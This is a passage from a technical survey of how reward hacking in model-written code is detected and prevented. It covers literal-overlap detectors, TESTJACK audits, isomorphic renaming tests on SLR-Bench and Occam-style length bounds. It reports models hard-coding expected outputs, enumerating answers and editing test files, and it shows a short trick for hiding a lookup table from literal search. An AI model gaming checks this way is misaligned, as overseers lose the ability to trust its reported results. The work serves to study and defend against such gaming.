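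About 7% of the 60,408 read-only attempts that failed the visible tests used hard-coding or special-casing. Jiang and colleagues missed these at first because they had sent GPT-5.4 only the attempts that passed or changed the tests. Their first screen also skipped very short solutions, so it missed 84 programs that passed by only printing the answer. After they completed the labels and refitted the 22-feature detector, its AUC on read-only attempts rose from 0.952 to 0.973. The test labels changed along with the training labels, so better training may not explain the whole rise.

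### Judging each collision

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses literal matching to audit code that has already passed a benchmark. An agent built on GPT-5.5 extracts the strings and numbers from the submitted change and finds those that also appear in the benchmark's tests. It must then judge each match, or *collision*, separately. Under its instructions, 0, the empty string and standard error messages are usually harmless, while exact expected outputs and unexplained checksums are suspect. A collision is also harmless if the task description requires the value, for instance by specifying the wording of an error message.

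A fixed list of common constants can't replace this judgement, because the same literal may be harmless in one program and a stored answer in another. For example, one audited task from the Open Library project requires code that moves readers' notes from one book record to another and reports how many moves failed because of a conflict. The official test contains only one conflict, so the expected number is 1. GPT-5.6 wrote code that reports 1 failure however many conflicts there are.

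A script that discards 0 and 1 would miss this collision, but one that keeps them would flag many legitimate programs. Reading the code does not fully settle the matter either. The example in the task description includes the phrase "one failure", and Yao and colleagues say that the literal alone does not prove deliberate gaming. They rejected the submission because it failed new tests, including one with several conflicts, that the reference solution passed.

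Somebody who understands the task therefore has to look at each collision. The auditing prompt uses the word "manually" for this step, but a language model agent does the checking and a second model reviews its work. To limit mistakes, the agent has to back any serious finding with a test that fails on the submitted code, or the finding is reduced to a note. The audit rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing submissions, but this figure covers defects of every kind and does not show how many submissions were hard-coded.

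Language models seem decent at detecting cheating, at least in short programs. When Gabor and colleagues compared seven models' judgements with human review, two models made no errors on problems whose tests were sound. GPT-5 made one error, flagging a legitimate solution because it contained an adjustable parameter. The sample had only twelve real cases of cheating, too few to rank the better models.

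### False alarms

Legitimate tables are the most obvious source of false alarms. If the visible examples are January and April, a table of all twelve month lengths has an output overlap of 2/2, the same as a table of only those two months, because the score does not depend on the other ten entries.

The output score can't detect memorisation on tasks with yes-or-no answers, because a correct program normally contains both "YES" and "NO", and so does a lookup table. The input overlap still helps, since a program that computes its answers rarely needs to contain the example inputs.

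Small ranges of values cause a similar problem. In ARC, a collection of puzzles about coloured grids, each colour is a digit from 0 to 9, so almost any program that handles colours will contain some of the digits in the examples. Matching whole grids or rows is much more informative than matching single cells.

A program that returns a constant is occasionally correct. In two of the nine disagreements in Jiang and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.4 had labelled a program as a shortcut because it always gave the same output, but that output was correct for every input.

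These problems affect the scores of honest code. On the read-only test problems, 7% of honest programs scored above 0.5 with the seven literal features, compared with 3% with the full set of 22 features.

### Misses

Hiding a stored value from a literal search takes very little effort. The following program returns exactly the same outputs as the dictionary in (b) for every whole number:

```python
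def b2(n): return {22: 4, 23: 9, 27: 49}.get(n + 20, -1) + 1
```

`b2` adds 20 to each key and subtracts 1 from each stored answer, then reverses both changes when it runs. None of the example inputs or outputs appear in its text, so both overlaps are zero. A program can also split a string in two and join the halves, or store its answers in encoded form. A structural check would still detect that `b2` looks up its argument in a dictionary, but it would detect nothing in the multiplied-out version of (c).

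Gabor and colleagues also count a solution as hard-coded if it opens the test file and copies the expected outputs. These outputs don't appear in the program's text, but searching the text for the test file's name would probably find such programs.

The largest group of programs that detectors miss contain no memorised examples. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, OpenAI's coding agent Codex was asked for a C compiler and produced a lookup table that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Deliberate exploits like this were rare, however, and much more of the gap between visible and held-out results came from programs whose features worked separately but failed in combination.

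The same is true to a lesser degree even where the prompt invited hard-coding. GPT-5.4 initially judged 41,252 read-only programs that had passed the visible tests, classing 16,490 as hard-coded or special-cased, 16,408 as honest and correct, and 8,354 as honest but wrong. A perfect detector of stored answers would remove only the first group, and about a third of the remaining programs would still be wrong.

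## Which tests does a lookup table fail and a rule pass?

A literal search finds nothing in `b2`, the dictionary with shifted values, or in the multiplied-out version of (c). Running them on the input 4 exposes both, because they return 0 and 11 instead of 17. To pass this kind of test, a program has to produce an answer it wasn't given, so hiding the answers it was given doesn't help. The choice of input still matters, as the outputs of the four programs show.

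| Test input | (a) rule | (b) dictionary | (c) disguised table | (d) prime test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (visible) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 (new) | 26 | 0 | 14 | 26 |
| 4 (new) | 17 | 0 | 11 | 16 |

The input 5 is new, but it is prime like the visible inputs, so the two tables fail on it and (d) passes. A tester who held back the pairs for 5, 11 and 13 would wrongly conclude that (d) generalises.

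A program that is wrong on a fraction e of inputs passes k randomly drawn tests with probability (1 − e)ᵏ. The dictionary is wrong on 97% of the numbers from 1 to 100, so it nearly always fails a single test. Program (d) is wrong on 75% and passes three tests less than 2% of the time. Mistakes that affect fewer inputs take far more tests to detect. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs passes ten tests about 60% of the time, and it takes 59 tests to bring that down to 5%.

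### Renaming the trains

Some tasks have no held-out examples. The train puzzles that GPT-5 answered with a list of cars come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark that *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) generates automatically. The generator picks a hidden rule, then draws random trains and uses the rule to label each one eastbound or westbound, until it has enough of both. The model sees all the labelled trains and writes a rule in the logic programming language Prolog. The judge runs that rule on the same trains, so a perfect score shows only that the answer fits the visible examples.

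The same rule can be written in many ways, so the judge cannot simply compare the answer with the hidden rule. Helff and colleagues instead propose Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, which keeps the model's answer but changes the names in the task. On the earlier two-train puzzle, in which only the eastbound train has a red car, the test has two stages.

1. The *extensional* check runs the answer on the original task. The answer must make every eastbound train eastbound and no westbound train eastbound.
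2. The *isomorphic* check first replaces every object name, so that train0 becomes t1, car0 becomes c1, and so on. Properties such as red and blue stay as they are. It then applies the same two requirements.

The rule "a train is eastbound if it has a red car" passes both checks, because t1 still has a red car. The list "train0 is eastbound" passes the extensional check but fails the isomorphic one, because it doesn't include t1. Helff and colleagues call any answer with this result a *reward shortcut*.

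The models took two kinds of shortcut. In blatant enumeration, the model lists the answers without writing a rule. For one puzzle, GPT-5 mini listed train0 through train9 one by one as eastbound. In obfuscated enumeration, the answer looks like a rule, but its conditions name particular cars, as GPT-5's did. This version also fails after renaming, because no train in the renamed task has a car called car0_1.

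The method needs only the model's final answer, so it works on commercial models whose internal states and full reasoning are hidden. It is a form of what software engineers call metamorphic testing, which checks a relation that must hold between two versions of an input. *LGMT* (2026) uses the same kind of renaming to test whether a language model reaches the same logical conclusion before and after. *ALBI* (2026) renames properties and relations rather than objects, and requires a rule-finding system still to find a correct rule. Both test the system that does the reasoning. A test for lookup tables should keep the answer fixed while the task changes, because a model given the renamed puzzle as a fresh task could write a new list with the new names and pass again.

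### Wrong rules that survive renaming

The renamed task contains the same trains, so any answer that depends only on their properties gets the same result in both checks, whether or not it is the intended rule. Suppose the red car in the small example is also long and the blue one is short. "Eastbound if it has a long car" then passes both checks, even if the hidden rule is about colour. This rule is the logical counterpart of program (d).

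A lookup table can also pass both checks if it stores descriptions of the trains instead of their names. A model could describe every eastbound train in full, giving the colour, length and position of each car, and join the descriptions with "or". This answer would pass as long as no westbound train matches one of the descriptions. Only new trains would expose it, and the SLR-Bench generator could supply any number of them because it has the hidden rule and can label whatever trains it generates.

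Most programming tasks also have no arbitrary names to change. In 2→5, the rule works on the value of the input, so replacing the input changes the correct answer. In many ARC puzzles, a correct program may have to paint something yellow, and it would fail if the tester swapped yellow for green. Renaming takes little effort and very reliably detects tables keyed by names, but it can't replace testing on new inputs.

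### How often models list the trains

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles, spread evenly over 20 difficulty levels. Across all the models, they count 40 shortcuts in levels 1–10 and 458 in levels 11–20. GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, produced 368 of them, about three quarters. The other models also produced more shortcuts on the harder puzzles, with 4 in levels 1–10 and 128 in levels 11–20.

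GPT-5 mini also took more shortcuts when it spent more effort on reasoning, with none at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use the extra computation to find weaknesses in the checker. But most of it seems to have gone into finding real rules, because the share of puzzles that GPT-5 mini solved under the isomorphic check rose from about 55% to 68% and then 80%. At high effort, it failed to find a valid rule for about 205 puzzles and wrote a list for about 40% of those.

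These numbers can reverse a ranking. The extensional check alone would count every shortcut as a solution, so its result is the sum of the table's two middle columns. The figures come from the *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, maintained by AIML-TUDA, the Darmstadt laboratory behind the paper.

| Model (reasoning effort) | Rules that survive renaming | Shortcuts | Score under the extensional check |
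|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (high) | 79.5% | 8.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 nano (medium) | 47.0% | 36.8% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 0.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 80.8% | 0.0% | 80.8% |
| o3-mini | 62.2% | 14.0% | 76.2% |

Without the renaming, GPT-5 nano would appear slightly better than GPT-5. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, it would score about 77%, compared with 50% for GPT-5, although it found a valid rule for only 3% of those puzzles.

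### Are shortcuts typical of RLVR models?

Helff and colleagues describe shortcuts as specific to models trained with RLVR. In their tests, the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3 produced shortcuts, while the GPT-4 models, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, none of which they class as RLVR-trained, produced none. But the evidence from Olmo 3 is weak. Olmo-3 7B and Olmo-3 32B, whose RLVR training is public, wrote no lists in 1,000 puzzles each. Only Olmo-3.1 32B, which had longer reinforcement learning, wrote any lists, 13 in total.

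The claim looks too broad when checked against the leaderboard, which covers many more models. Of its 56 entries, some of which are the same model at different effort levels, 30 have no shortcuts. Those 30 include Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-5.4 mini and the two larger Qwen-3.5 models. Developers don't always publish how they train reasoning models, but it would be surprising if none of these had gone through RLVR. At the other extreme, GPT-5 nano has 368 shortcuts at medium effort and 325 at high effort.

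The entries add up to 1,143 shortcuts, of which 1,111 (about 97%) come from OpenAI's models, including its open-weight GPT-OSS models. Model size does not explain this well. Ministral-3 3B has no shortcuts, and at medium effort GPT-OSS 120B has 57 while the smaller GPT-OSS 20B has 5. A more likely explanation is that some models were trained on tasks whose checkers accepted lists and others were not, but OpenAI has not published the details needed to check this. The laboratory's page for its testing tool, AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, attributes the behaviour only to "some LLMs", which is a weaker claim than the paper's.

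The leaderboard also weakens the link between shortcuts and reasoning effort. GPT-OSS 120B produced 4 shortcuts at low effort, 57 at medium and 11 at high. GPT-5 nano's count also fell slightly from medium to high. These drops may be partly because models find more real rules at high effort, as GPT-OSS 120B did. More of GPT-5 nano's answers also failed because they were invalid Prolog. Only 85% were valid at high effort, compared with 99% at medium.

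### Training with and without the renaming check

Comparing finished models cannot show what caused the shortcuts, so Helff and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They took Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open model with 7 billion parameters that had not yet had reinforcement learning, and trained two copies on SLR-Bench with the standard Olmo 3 recipe for about 500 steps each. The only difference was that one copy's reward came from the extensional check and the other's from the isomorphic check. The maximum reward was 10. The researchers measured both rewards throughout both runs.

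With the extensional check, the two rewards stayed close until about step 250. The extensional reward then kept climbing while the isomorphic one levelled off, and after 500 steps they were about 3.5 points apart. With the isomorphic check, the difference stayed near zero. If every answer earned either 0 or 10, a gap of 3.5 points would mean that about 35% of attempts were shortcuts, but partial credit would change that percentage. The gap's late appearance fits the earlier calculation about rewarding whatever passes, in which training strengthens a cheat only once the model has begun to try it.

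The experiment is good evidence that a checker that accepts lists can teach a model to write lists, but much weaker evidence that the renaming check produces a better reasoner. Suppose the first run had ended with an extensional reward of 8 and an isomorphic reward of 4.5, and the second with 4.5 on both. The gap would have disappeared, but the second model would have found no more rules than the first. If the second run had ended with 6 on both, the check would have helped. We therefore need to compare the two runs' final isomorphic rewards to tell whether the check helped. Helff and colleagues plot these rewards, but they base their conclusions on the gap and do not claim that the second run ended higher. Even a higher reward would only measure performance on trains the model had seen in the prompt.

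AIML-TUDA later trained a model, *OlmoLogic 7B Think*, for much longer with the isomorphic check. Training ran for 3,350 steps on a mixture of train puzzles and Olmo 3's usual training tasks. The model scored 45.1 on SLR-Bench, compared with 15.1 for the ordinary Olmo-3-7B-Think. On other logic benchmarks that were not part of its training, it averaged 64.4, compared with 59.1. A control model, AIML-TUDA's *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*, trained for the same number of steps without the train puzzles and scored 15.7 on SLR-Bench and 59.1 on the other benchmarks, so extra training alone does not explain the difference.

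Training on puzzles with a strict checker therefore raised accuracy, and some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. How much the strictness contributed is unknown, because no third model trained on the same puzzles with the extensional check. The reward also included a bonus for shorter rules, which would have discouraged long lists anyway.

### Held-out tests against model judges

In *EvilGenie*, the benchmark of contest problems described earlier, Gabor and colleagues compared held-out tests with language-model judges as ways to detect cheating. They held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the coding agents. They treated a submission as a suspected cheat if it passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. The model judge saw the problem and the final code, but not the tests. People then reviewed the suspicious cases.

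For the 145 problems with sound tests, the percentages that Gabor and colleagues report for the three agents correspond to these numbers of submissions.

| Type of submission | Passed all tests | Failed only hidden tests | Failed visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Hard-coded answers | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Changed or deleted test files | 6 | 0 | 0 |

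Held-out tests detected cheating poorly here. They flagged nine submissions, but only two of those had hard-coded answers. They could not flag the other two hard-coded programs, which had already failed the visible tests. The six submissions in the last row, all from Google's Gemini CLI, solved their problems correctly despite what the agent did to the test files.

On the nine problems with faulty or overly narrow tests, the hidden tests flagged five more hard-coded programs. Across all the problems, they flagged 7 of 13 such programs.

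The model judge, GPT-5, did better. In 308 submissions from the other two agents, it missed two of the twelve cheats and wrongly flagged three other programs. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test, which expected an answer containing 0 although the task asked for positive integers. The agent had added special code to pass this test, and a judge that had not seen the test could easily mistake that code for an ordinary bug. Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests add very little to a good model judge, and they used only the judge when they extended the study to more models.

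That conclusion is about finding cheats. A program that a judge considers honest may still not work, and more than a third of the honest attempts failed at least one test. Held-out tests measure whether a program works on new inputs. When a correct algorithm fails one because it runs too slowly, the failure is a false alarm for someone looking for cheats but a real problem for someone who wants to use the program. The number of failures also helps to distinguish honest programs from lookup tables. Each of the four honest programs in the middle column failed exactly one hidden test, whereas a plain lookup table would normally fail almost all of them.

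The heuristics are a more serious problem for held-out tests, because the tests can fail to detect them. Six heuristics passed the visible tests, and three of these, the Claude Code programs mentioned earlier, passed the hidden tests too. Gabor and colleagues attribute this to a poor distribution of test cases in the original benchmark. If a heuristic that returns 0 for every large input is right for nearly all the large inputs in the test file, it is also right for nearly all those in a random 30% of the file. Random splitting hides the individual answers from the agent, but the hidden tests still have the same peculiarities as the visible ones.

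Hidden tests work much better when the tester knows which mistakes to look for. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated 100 wrong programs for simple tasks such as reversing a string or counting vowels. Some hard-coded answers to the visible tests, and others printed the expected text without returning it. A loose checker accepted 55. It accepted 26 once it required the right return value, and none after Ray added hidden tests. Ray points out that the zero applies only to these generated cases. The wrong programs came from a short list of known tricks, so they are a much easier test of the checker than real submissions from a capable model would be.

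### A memoriser that passes new tests

A program can also pass held-out tests by storing so many examples that the held-out ones are nearly copies of them. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) compares programs written by language models with a deliberately built memoriser. The task was to predict the next state of a simulated software project from its current state and an action. The state records the outstanding work, the number of bugs and the technical debt (past shortcuts that cause trouble later). At one point, the simulation adds a quarter of the debt, rounded down, to the number of bugs.

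The memoriser stored 10,000 transitions produced by random actions. For each new case, it found the most similar stored state and action and returned the recorded result, so it is a lookup table with flexible key matching. Schwoebel and colleagues tested it on eight new simulations with the same kind of random actions, and it predicted all eight exactly. They then tested it on cases chosen to reach every branch of the simulation's rules, such as an empty work queue or a value at its limit, and it got 30% of them right.

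The lookup table looked perfect in new simulations because random actions keep returning the project to familiar states, for which the table has an answer, and seldom reach unusual ones.

In another comparison, each method had to learn from 1,000 random transitions. One was a 7-billion-parameter language model that was given the transitions, but not the rules, and wrote a program to explain them. Schwoebel and colleagues tested each method on the chosen cases and on cases with values ten times as large.

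| Method | Chosen cases | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Program written from the rules themselves | 100% | 100% |
| Program written from the transitions | 43% | 43% |
| Small neural network | 40% | 0% |
| Nearest-neighbour memoriser | 17% | 0% |

The second program was wrong more than half the time, but its accuracy did not change with the size of the numbers, because it used a rule that was not quite right. The memoriser and the neural network failed completely on numbers outside the range they were given. A sharp drop in accuracy on larger inputs is therefore a sign of stored values, while a poor score at every size suggests a wrong rule, as with program (d).

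A stronger coding model, with 30 billion parameters, did not find a better rule from this data. It reproduced about 90% of the transitions it had seen but scored 33% on the chosen cases. Schwoebel and colleagues attribute this to the data, because random actions rarely show how debt affects bugs.

### Choosing informative inputs

A held-out input is informative if the programs that fit the visible examples give different answers to it. In the running example, all four programs give different answers to the input 4.

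Schwoebel and colleagues tested this idea on the simulated project. They listed 108 possible versions of its rules, picked one as the truth, and eliminated every version that made a wrong prediction. They compared choosing actions at random with choosing the action that best divided the remaining versions, breaking ties in favour of the action that builds up debt. Over five different true rules, the second procedure needed 11.2 observations on average and the random one needed 14.7. The random procedure never identified two of the five rules within its budget, the two in which debt is divided by a large number before it affects the bugs. If the divisor is 8, for instance, debt has no effect until it reaches 8, and random actions may never take it that far.

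In practice, nobody can list all the programs that fit a set of examples, but a tester can sample a few dozen from a language model and look for inputs on which their outputs differ. A difference does not show which output is right, so the tester also needs a reference solution or a clear specification.

Without such a sample, it is best to choose test inputs that lack what the visible examples have in common. If the examples are all prime, the tester should add composite numbers, and if they are all small, much larger ones. Inputs that together exercise every branch of a reference solution are useful for the same reason. A random split of one test file includes such inputs only by chance.

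Memorisers do especially badly on pairs of nearly identical inputs with different correct answers. SLR-Bench can generate such pairs with an option called mirror sampling, which produces an eastbound and a westbound train that are identical except for the facts the hidden rule uses. Suppose the rule is about red cars, and two new trains differ only in the colour of one car. A table that returns the label of the most similar stored train will often give both trains the same label and so get one wrong, while the rule gets both right. Such pairs also expose the mistaken rule about long cars, because the two trains have cars of the same lengths.

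Unusual inputs must still be valid, since invalid inputs caused some of the misleading failures in Zhang's audit. They must also not be used to compute the reward. A developer can add them to the training tests to make those tests stricter, but they then become visible examples, and the developer needs new inputs to measure generalisation.

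## Why should penalising tables or length favour programs that generalise?

Testing whether a program works on new inputs requires spare examples with known answers, and often there are none. We must then choose among the programs that pass the existing tests by looking at the programs themselves. Learning theory gives one reason to choose a short one. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) proved in *Occam's razor* that a learner will generalise, in a precise sense, if it can efficiently find a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits its observations.

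The formula that Wang and colleagues used for the word-splitting task does not work for Python, because Python has infinitely many programs. An argument from length works for both, because there are only finitely many programs of any given length.

### The counting argument

Suppose that, before seeing any examples, we fix a code that represents every program as a string of 0s and 1s. A program's *description length*, L, is the number of bits in its string. The examples are m inputs drawn independently from some distribution, with their correct outputs.

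1. Take one bad program, meaning one that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. It passes all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. If there are many bad programs, one of them may pass by luck. The chance that at least one does is no more than the sum of their separate chances.
3. There are at most 2ᴸ programs of L bits, so the chance that some bad one passes is at most 2ᴸ × e^(−εm).
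4. Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives the Occam bound.

error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With probability at least 1 − δ, every L-bit program that fits all m examples has an error rate no higher than this. These steps cover a single length L. To cover all lengths together, one can use a code in which no program's string is the beginning of another's, and allow each L-bit program a failure chance of δ/2ᴸ. These chances then add up to at most δ, and the formula stays the same.

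Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, also describe this as a kind of compression. A short program that fits the data can compute all m outputs from the m inputs, so it is a compact record of the outputs. A lookup table does not compress them. In their setting, where each input has n bits and each answer is yes or no, the table takes n + 1 bits per example, and they would not expect it to predict anything.

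### What the bound gives in numbers

For a 120-bit rule, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, L ln 2 is about 83.2 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. Their sum divided by 1,000 is about 0.086, so with 95% confidence the error rate is at most about 8.6%.

A table that stores 16 bits per example grows in length with m, so its bound is 16 ln 2 + 3.0/m, which is above 11 for any number of examples. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The same is true of any program that uses more than about 1.44 bits per example.

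| Visible examples | Bound for the 120-bit rule | Bound for the table |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.7 (no guarantee) | 12.1 (no guarantee) |
| 100 | 86% | 11.1 (no guarantee) |
| 1,000 | 8.6% | 11.1 (no guarantee) |
| 100,000 | 0.09% | 11.1 (no guarantee) |

An ARC puzzle typically comes with about three examples, which is too few to give even the 120-bit rule a guarantee. A more efficient code would not help much. Even if somebody picked a single program in advance and it passed all three examples, step 1 without the approximation would still allow an error rate of up to 63% at the same confidence.

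With three examples, the table is also shorter than the rule, at 48 bits against 120. It stays shorter until the eighth example, so a plain length penalty would favour the table on a task with a few small examples. ARC examples are much larger. A 10 × 10 grid in ten colours takes about 332 bits, so a table of three output grids needs nearly 1,000. A simplicity score for ARC programs will therefore usually penalise a table of whole grids, but whether it selects correct programs has to be tested experimentally.

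### What the bound leaves open

The guarantee covers only inputs from the same source as the examples. A long run of prime examples would give program (d), the prime test, an excellent bound, although it is wrong on every number that isn't prime. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) notes that the theorem also requires error-free examples. The tests supplied with a coding problem seldom meet these conditions, because their author usually picks them by hand.

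A program without a guarantee may still be correct. The full table of month lengths, for instance, is correct, but it uses several bits for each example and so has no useful bound.

The proof doesn't really depend on simplicity either. Step 3 only needs the candidates to be few, and short programs are few. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, Shalizi (2010) illustrates this with a deliberately odd set of rules. Shalizi numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number is p^(p^p) for some prime p no larger than the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, that leaves 168 rules, most of them enormously long. If one of them fitted all the examples, its error rate would be at most 0.8%, a much better guarantee than the 120-bit rule gets.

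However, none of those 168 rules is likely to fit a real task. Preferring short programs helps in practice because people tend to set tasks that have short solutions, a tendency the theorem neither assumes nor proves.

### Length and overlap

This argument applies less directly to a penalty on input-output overlap. Each stored example makes a program longer, so high overlap is often a sign of a long program, but overlap and length can differ widely. The lengths in the table below are for the expression that each program returns, without optional spaces and at 7 bits per character.

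| Program | Length in bits | Input overlap | Output overlap | Wrong on 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) rule | 35 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0 |
| (b) dictionary | 168 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 97 |
| (b) with `n*n + 1` as its default | 196 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0 |
| `b2`, the dictionary with shifted values | 224 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 97 |
| (c) disguised table | 161 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 97 |
| (c) multiplied out | 140 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 97 |
| (d) prime test | 203 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 75 |

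The rule is the shortest program by a wide margin, but its perfect overlap score is shared by three programs that are usually wrong. Shifting the dictionary's values removes all its overlap and makes it longer, which lowers an overlap penalty but raises a length penalty. Because a table for any set of examples can be rewritten this way, low overlap on its own can't provide a bound like Occam's.

Length has its own weakness because it depends on how somebody writes the program. Python treats True as 1, so `n*n + is_prime(n)` gives the same result as (d) in 105 bits. Including the code for `is_prime` would make either version longer.

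With fewer examples, length can't distinguish the right rule from a wrong one. The expressions `n*n+1` and `5*n-5` are equally long, and both fit the first two pairs, 2→5 and 3→10. The third pair rules out `5*n-5`, which gives 30 instead of 50 for an input of 7.

### A language model's probability as a code length

Counting characters is a crude way to measure simplicity, because it charges as much for a familiar line of code as for random text. A language model offers an alternative. It gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and multiplying these gives a probability P for the whole program. Any set of probabilities over programs corresponds to a code in which a program takes

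L = −log₂ P

bits, rounded up if it must be a whole number. A program with probability 1/1,024 takes 10 bits. If the model gives a rule a probability of about one in a million, the rule takes 20 bits however many characters it has, and with 1,000 examples its bound is 1.7%.

A code of this kind may also penalise legitimate tables less. The lengths of the twelve months appear together in many published programs, so a model would probably predict that list easily and give it a short code, while a list of arbitrary stored answers would still need a long one.

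This works only if the model hasn't seen the examples. Once they are in the prompt, a table that copies them can be very probable. If the model writes the table in 30% of its attempts, the table's code length is only 1.7 bits, and the formula would give a tight bound for a program that only copies the examples. One solution is to compute P from a prompt that describes the task without its examples. Another is to show the model some of the examples and use the rest to choose among its programs.

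### Two hundred examples and five programs

Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) take the second route in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, means choosing whatever makes the fewest errors on the data.) They used 13 artificial tasks with yes-or-no answers, most of them on strings of 100 bits or digits. In one, the model had to work out whether ten particular bits, in unknown positions, contained an odd number of 1s. Other tasks involved palindromes, balanced brackets and 100-digit prime numbers.

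Each task came with 200 labelled examples. The model saw 100 of them and wrote up to five Python programs. A script discarded duplicates and programs that failed to run, then chose the remaining program with the fewest errors on the other 100 examples. The model got no feedback from that second set. Singhal and colleagues then tested the chosen program on 10,000 new inputs.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five of the tasks, where guessing gets about 50%. The networks had between 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters and learned from the same 200 examples. Each percentage is the best of three results.

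| Method | Ten-bit parity | Cellular automaton | Primes | Primes, shifted by 47 | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs by GPT-5, which could run code | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80.6 | 50.1 |
| Programs by GPT-5, without running code | 50.4 | 50.2 | 52.9 | 64.0 | 50.2 |
| Answers directly from GPT-5, which could run code | 79.0 | 46.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 | 46.0 |
| Network trained from scratch | 51.3 | 50.2 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 51.0 |
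| Fine-tuned network | 50.7 | 50.8 | 58.9 | 60.3 | 51.2 |

GPT-5 with tools found a perfect program for ten of the 13 tasks. More data did not help the networks generalise. A smaller network, trained from scratch on 100,000 examples of ten-bit parity, fitted nearly all of them but scored 50.7% on new inputs, so it had in effect memorised the examples in its weights.

The script selected programs only by their errors on the second set, not by their length. The Occam bound could not have helped, because at 200 examples its limit on the error rate was above 1, and so ruled nothing out, for all three tasks on which Singhal and colleagues calculated it. Their figures for ten-bit parity imply a reference program of about 103 characters, or 721 bits, for which the bound is about 2.5.

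The prompt asked for a "concise" function, which may have steered GPT-5 towards short rules. Singhal and colleagues tried five other wordings and got almost the same results, but all five also asked for something concise, short or compact, so we can't tell whether the request mattered.

The argument does provide a guarantee when there are far fewer programs to count. The five programs existed before anyone used the second set of examples, so step 3 has 5 candidates instead of 2ᴸ. With 95% confidence, a program that makes no mistakes on those 100 examples has an error rate of at most (ln 5 + ln 20)/100, or 4.6%, whatever its length. A table of the first 100 examples would get about half the second set wrong, so the script would reject it without examining its text.

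The success therefore depended on GPT-5 writing a good program within five attempts. Singhal and colleagues use the term *proposal mass* for the probability that a single attempt is good enough. If it is 20%, five attempts include at least one good program about two times in three. Picking characters at random would almost never produce one, since there are about 10²¹ strings of just ten characters.

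Two of the harder tasks suggest that a rule's familiarity matters more here than its length. Labelling a number by whether n + 47 is prime takes only a few more characters than testing n itself, but accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6%. In the SHA-256 task, the label depends on whether a standard scrambling function outputs an odd number of 1s. Python's library includes that function, so the rule fits on a line or two, but nothing in the examples points to it, and no method did much better than guessing. The comparison with the networks also favours GPT-5 somewhat, because GPT-5 already knew the standard tests for primes.

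### Shortening programs that already pass

Before language models, researchers tested similar ideas on programs produced by automated search. Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, used genetic programming, which starts with random programs and repeatedly mutates the better ones. They took evolved programs that passed every training case for 24 introductory programming problems. They then deleted small pieces of each program at random, keeping a deletion only if the results on the training cases stayed the same.

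After 10,000 such steps, most programs had shrunk to half their size or less. The share that also passed the hidden tests rose from 65% to 76%. About a third of the simplified versions of failing programs passed, while just over 1% of the simplified versions of good programs failed. The comparison is between versions of the same program, so the gain can't be due to easier problems having shorter solutions.

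The running example shows why deletion can help. Deleting the condition and second branch from (d), or the extra product from (c), leaves only the rule, which still passes the visible examples. The plain dictionary doesn't improve, because deleting any entry makes a visible example fail. Simplification therefore removes code that isn't needed to pass the visible examples, but it leaves a minimal lookup table unchanged.

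Simplification can also delete code that matters only for unseen inputs. One evolved program for a problem called Double Letters worked before simplification and often failed afterwards. Helmuth and colleagues compared five deletion methods, and the one that produced the smallest programs ranked last for generalisation, although the differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

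More examples help this kind of search too. Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, gave the same genetic programming system and GPT-4o either 200 or 50 examples for each of 25 tasks. Given only examples, both solved fewer tasks with 50 than with 200. When GPT-4o also had a written description, it did no worse with 50, probably because the description ruled out many of the programs that fitted the examples.

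### Smaller languages and forbidden edits

Restricting the programming language also reduces the number of wrong candidates. In *Overfitting in Synthesis* (2019), Padhi, Millstein and colleagues ran five synthesis tools on 180 problems with six languages for conditions on whole numbers. The smallest language allowed only equality tests, and the largest allowed arbitrary arithmetic. Each tool proposed a condition that fitted its examples, and a checker either proved it correct or returned a counterexample, which became a new example.

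A richer language made some problems solvable but caused failures on others. When one tool gained multiplication by a constant, it failed on 21 problems that it could solve with a smaller language. Part of the harm came from having more programs to search. In a closer study of another tool, 67% of the slowdowns involved no extra counterexamples, while 27% did involve extra counterexamples, the sign of overfitting. On one problem, that tool needed 19 rounds with a small language and 88 with the largest.

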